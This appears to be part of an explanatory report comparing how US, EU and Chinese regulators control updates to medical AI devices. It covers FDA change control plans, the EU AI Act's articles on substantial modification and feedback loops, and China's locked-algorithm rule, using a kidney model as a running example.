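Counts of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) show that the plans have become more common. They don't show how many plans allow automatic updates, because they also include plans in which people approve every version.

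| Period and source | AI devices authorised | With a PCCP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years to the end of 2024, *Predetermined Change Control Plans* | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 2023 to 2025, Dabek and colleagues | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| April to June 2026, Innolitics | 86 | 12 | 14% |

The periods overlap and the sources may have counted differently, so the rows don't form an exact trend. If the first two counts are comparable, at least 28 of the 43 devices in the second row received their plans in 2025. Another 38 devices, none of which use AI, had plans by the end of 2024, since the 2022 law applies to all medical devices.

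A PCCP also doesn't show that a device has changed, because the manufacturer may never use its permission to retrain the model. These counts don't include the most useful figures, which would be how many updates manufacturers released under these plans and how many of those updates failed their tests.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the EU, medical AI must satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024. Under device law, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk products before sale. The AI Act generally classes a medical AI system as high-risk if it needs such an assessment, and the notified body then checks the Act's requirements in the same procedure.

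Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this means either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the manufacturer didn't plan at the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance. The technical documentation must describe these changes, their effect on performance and the measures that will keep the system compliant.

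This exception works much like a PCCP. If the kidney software's documentation states that b₀ can move by up to 0.5 and gives test results for that range, an update within the range would probably qualify. A promise that "the model will improve with experience" probably wouldn't, because an assessor couldn't tell what would change or by how much.

The EU gives manufacturers less help with writing such a plan than the FDA does. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* criticizes the Act for not making clear which changes are substantial and for offering no specific guidance on monitoring algorithms that change. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. Until there is a shared standard, two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about the same update.

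The exception applies only to the AI Act. Under the device regulation, a notified body may still have to approve a change that could affect safety or performance. A planned update could therefore satisfy Article 43 and still have to wait for approval under the device regulation. The manufacturer might avoid this wait by having the full range of permitted changes assessed at the start, but the device regulation doesn't contain a procedure for this as explicit as the FDA's.

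### The AI Act on feedback loops

Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures to address any feedback loops that remain.

The developer of the kidney model could respond by correcting the training data for the effects of treatment, though Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method. The developer would find it harder to argue that monitoring overall accuracy alone was enough.

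The wording of Article 15 seems too narrow to cover every system whose outputs affect its training data. The Act's preamble describes continued learning as software "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On that reading, the article wouldn't cover a locked model that staff retrain every six months, even though its alerts affect its training data in the same way. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This means manufacturers that retrain offline still have to address the issue.

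Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which should help investigators reconstruct what happened to a patient. If the model learns online, investigators would also need the parameters it was using at the time, but the article doesn't expressly require the manufacturer to keep every past set.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the device regulation is the main control on how these products change. The EU is also considering reforming that regulation.

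### China's locked algorithms

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) requires algorithms to stay locked while in use. A hospital couldn't let the kidney model adjust its parameters on the ward, even within narrow limits. The manufacturer could still collect new data, retrain the model elsewhere and release another version.

The NMPA divides updates into major and minor. The manufacturer needs approval before releasing a major update but can handle a minor one through its own quality system. Correcting a spelling mistake on the kidney software's screen would be minor. Giving the model new inputs, or retraining it in a way that significantly changed its measured performance, would normally be major. An improvement in performance could therefore need approval too, which makes sense if the regulator wants to check that the improvement is real.

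This system has the advantages of stable versions, but a necessary correction may have to wait for approval. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast patients change and how quickly the NMPA reviews updates.

It is less clear how the rule would apply to a device like the iLet. A regulator could regard its fixed learning rule as the locked algorithm and the doses it learns as the user's data, or could treat the whole process as prohibited learning.

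Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, explain that the NMPA supervises a product from its initial requirements through data collection, design and testing to software updates. Manufacturers have to show how performance varies with factors such as the patient's age, the type of scanner and the mix of diseases. (Liu and Yu's affiliations include a research institute of United Imaging, a Chinese device maker, so theirs isn't a fully independent view of the regulator.)

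They also turned the NMPA's guideline into a seven-item checklist and applied it to an authorised system that detects breast lesions on ultrasound. The system's public review summary covered every item except traceability, the records that link an algorithm's requirements to its design, code, tests and risks. The manufacturer may well have given these records to the NMPA, but outsiders can't check them. The NMPA publishes review summaries for only a limited number of products, so hospitals can't easily learn how it judged a particular update.

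### Comparing the rules

The table leaves out many exceptions, but it shows where each regulator places the check.

| Rules | What may change without a new approval | Who checks an update | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, with a PCCP | Changes that follow the authorised plan | The manufacturer, or its software if the plan allows | Before each release, by a method the FDA has already reviewed |
| US, without a PCCP | Changes that don't significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, and the FDA for significant changes | Before release |
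| EU AI Act | Changes determined at the first assessment | The manufacturer, within the range a notified body assessed | Mainly before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
| EU device regulation | Changes that can't affect safety or performance | The manufacturer, and a notified body for the rest | Before release |
| China | Minor updates to an algorithm that stays locked in use | The manufacturer, and the NMPA for major updates | Before release |

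All three systems let a manufacturer retrain the kidney model every six months and release each version after testing it. They differ mainly in whether the manufacturer needs approval for each version. A US company with a PCCP may not need it, but a Chinese company will if its updates are major.

Regulators disagree more about restricted online learning than about the unrestricted kind. The rules in the United States and the EU would in principle allow b₀ to adjust itself within fixed limits, but China's would not. A neural network that changed all its weights after every patient, with no test and no limits, would have no clear route to approval in any of the three.

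Several other countries are moving towards the American approach. In 2023, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes "burgeoning global adoption" of such plans. A manufacturer might eventually use one plan in several countries, though one regulator could still accept a range of changes that another considers too wide.

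A plan is useful to hospitals only if they know what it allows. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. The radiology summaries lacked retraining thresholds, so hospitals will probably have to ask for these before signing a contract, and also ask which changes happen automatically and who can stop them.
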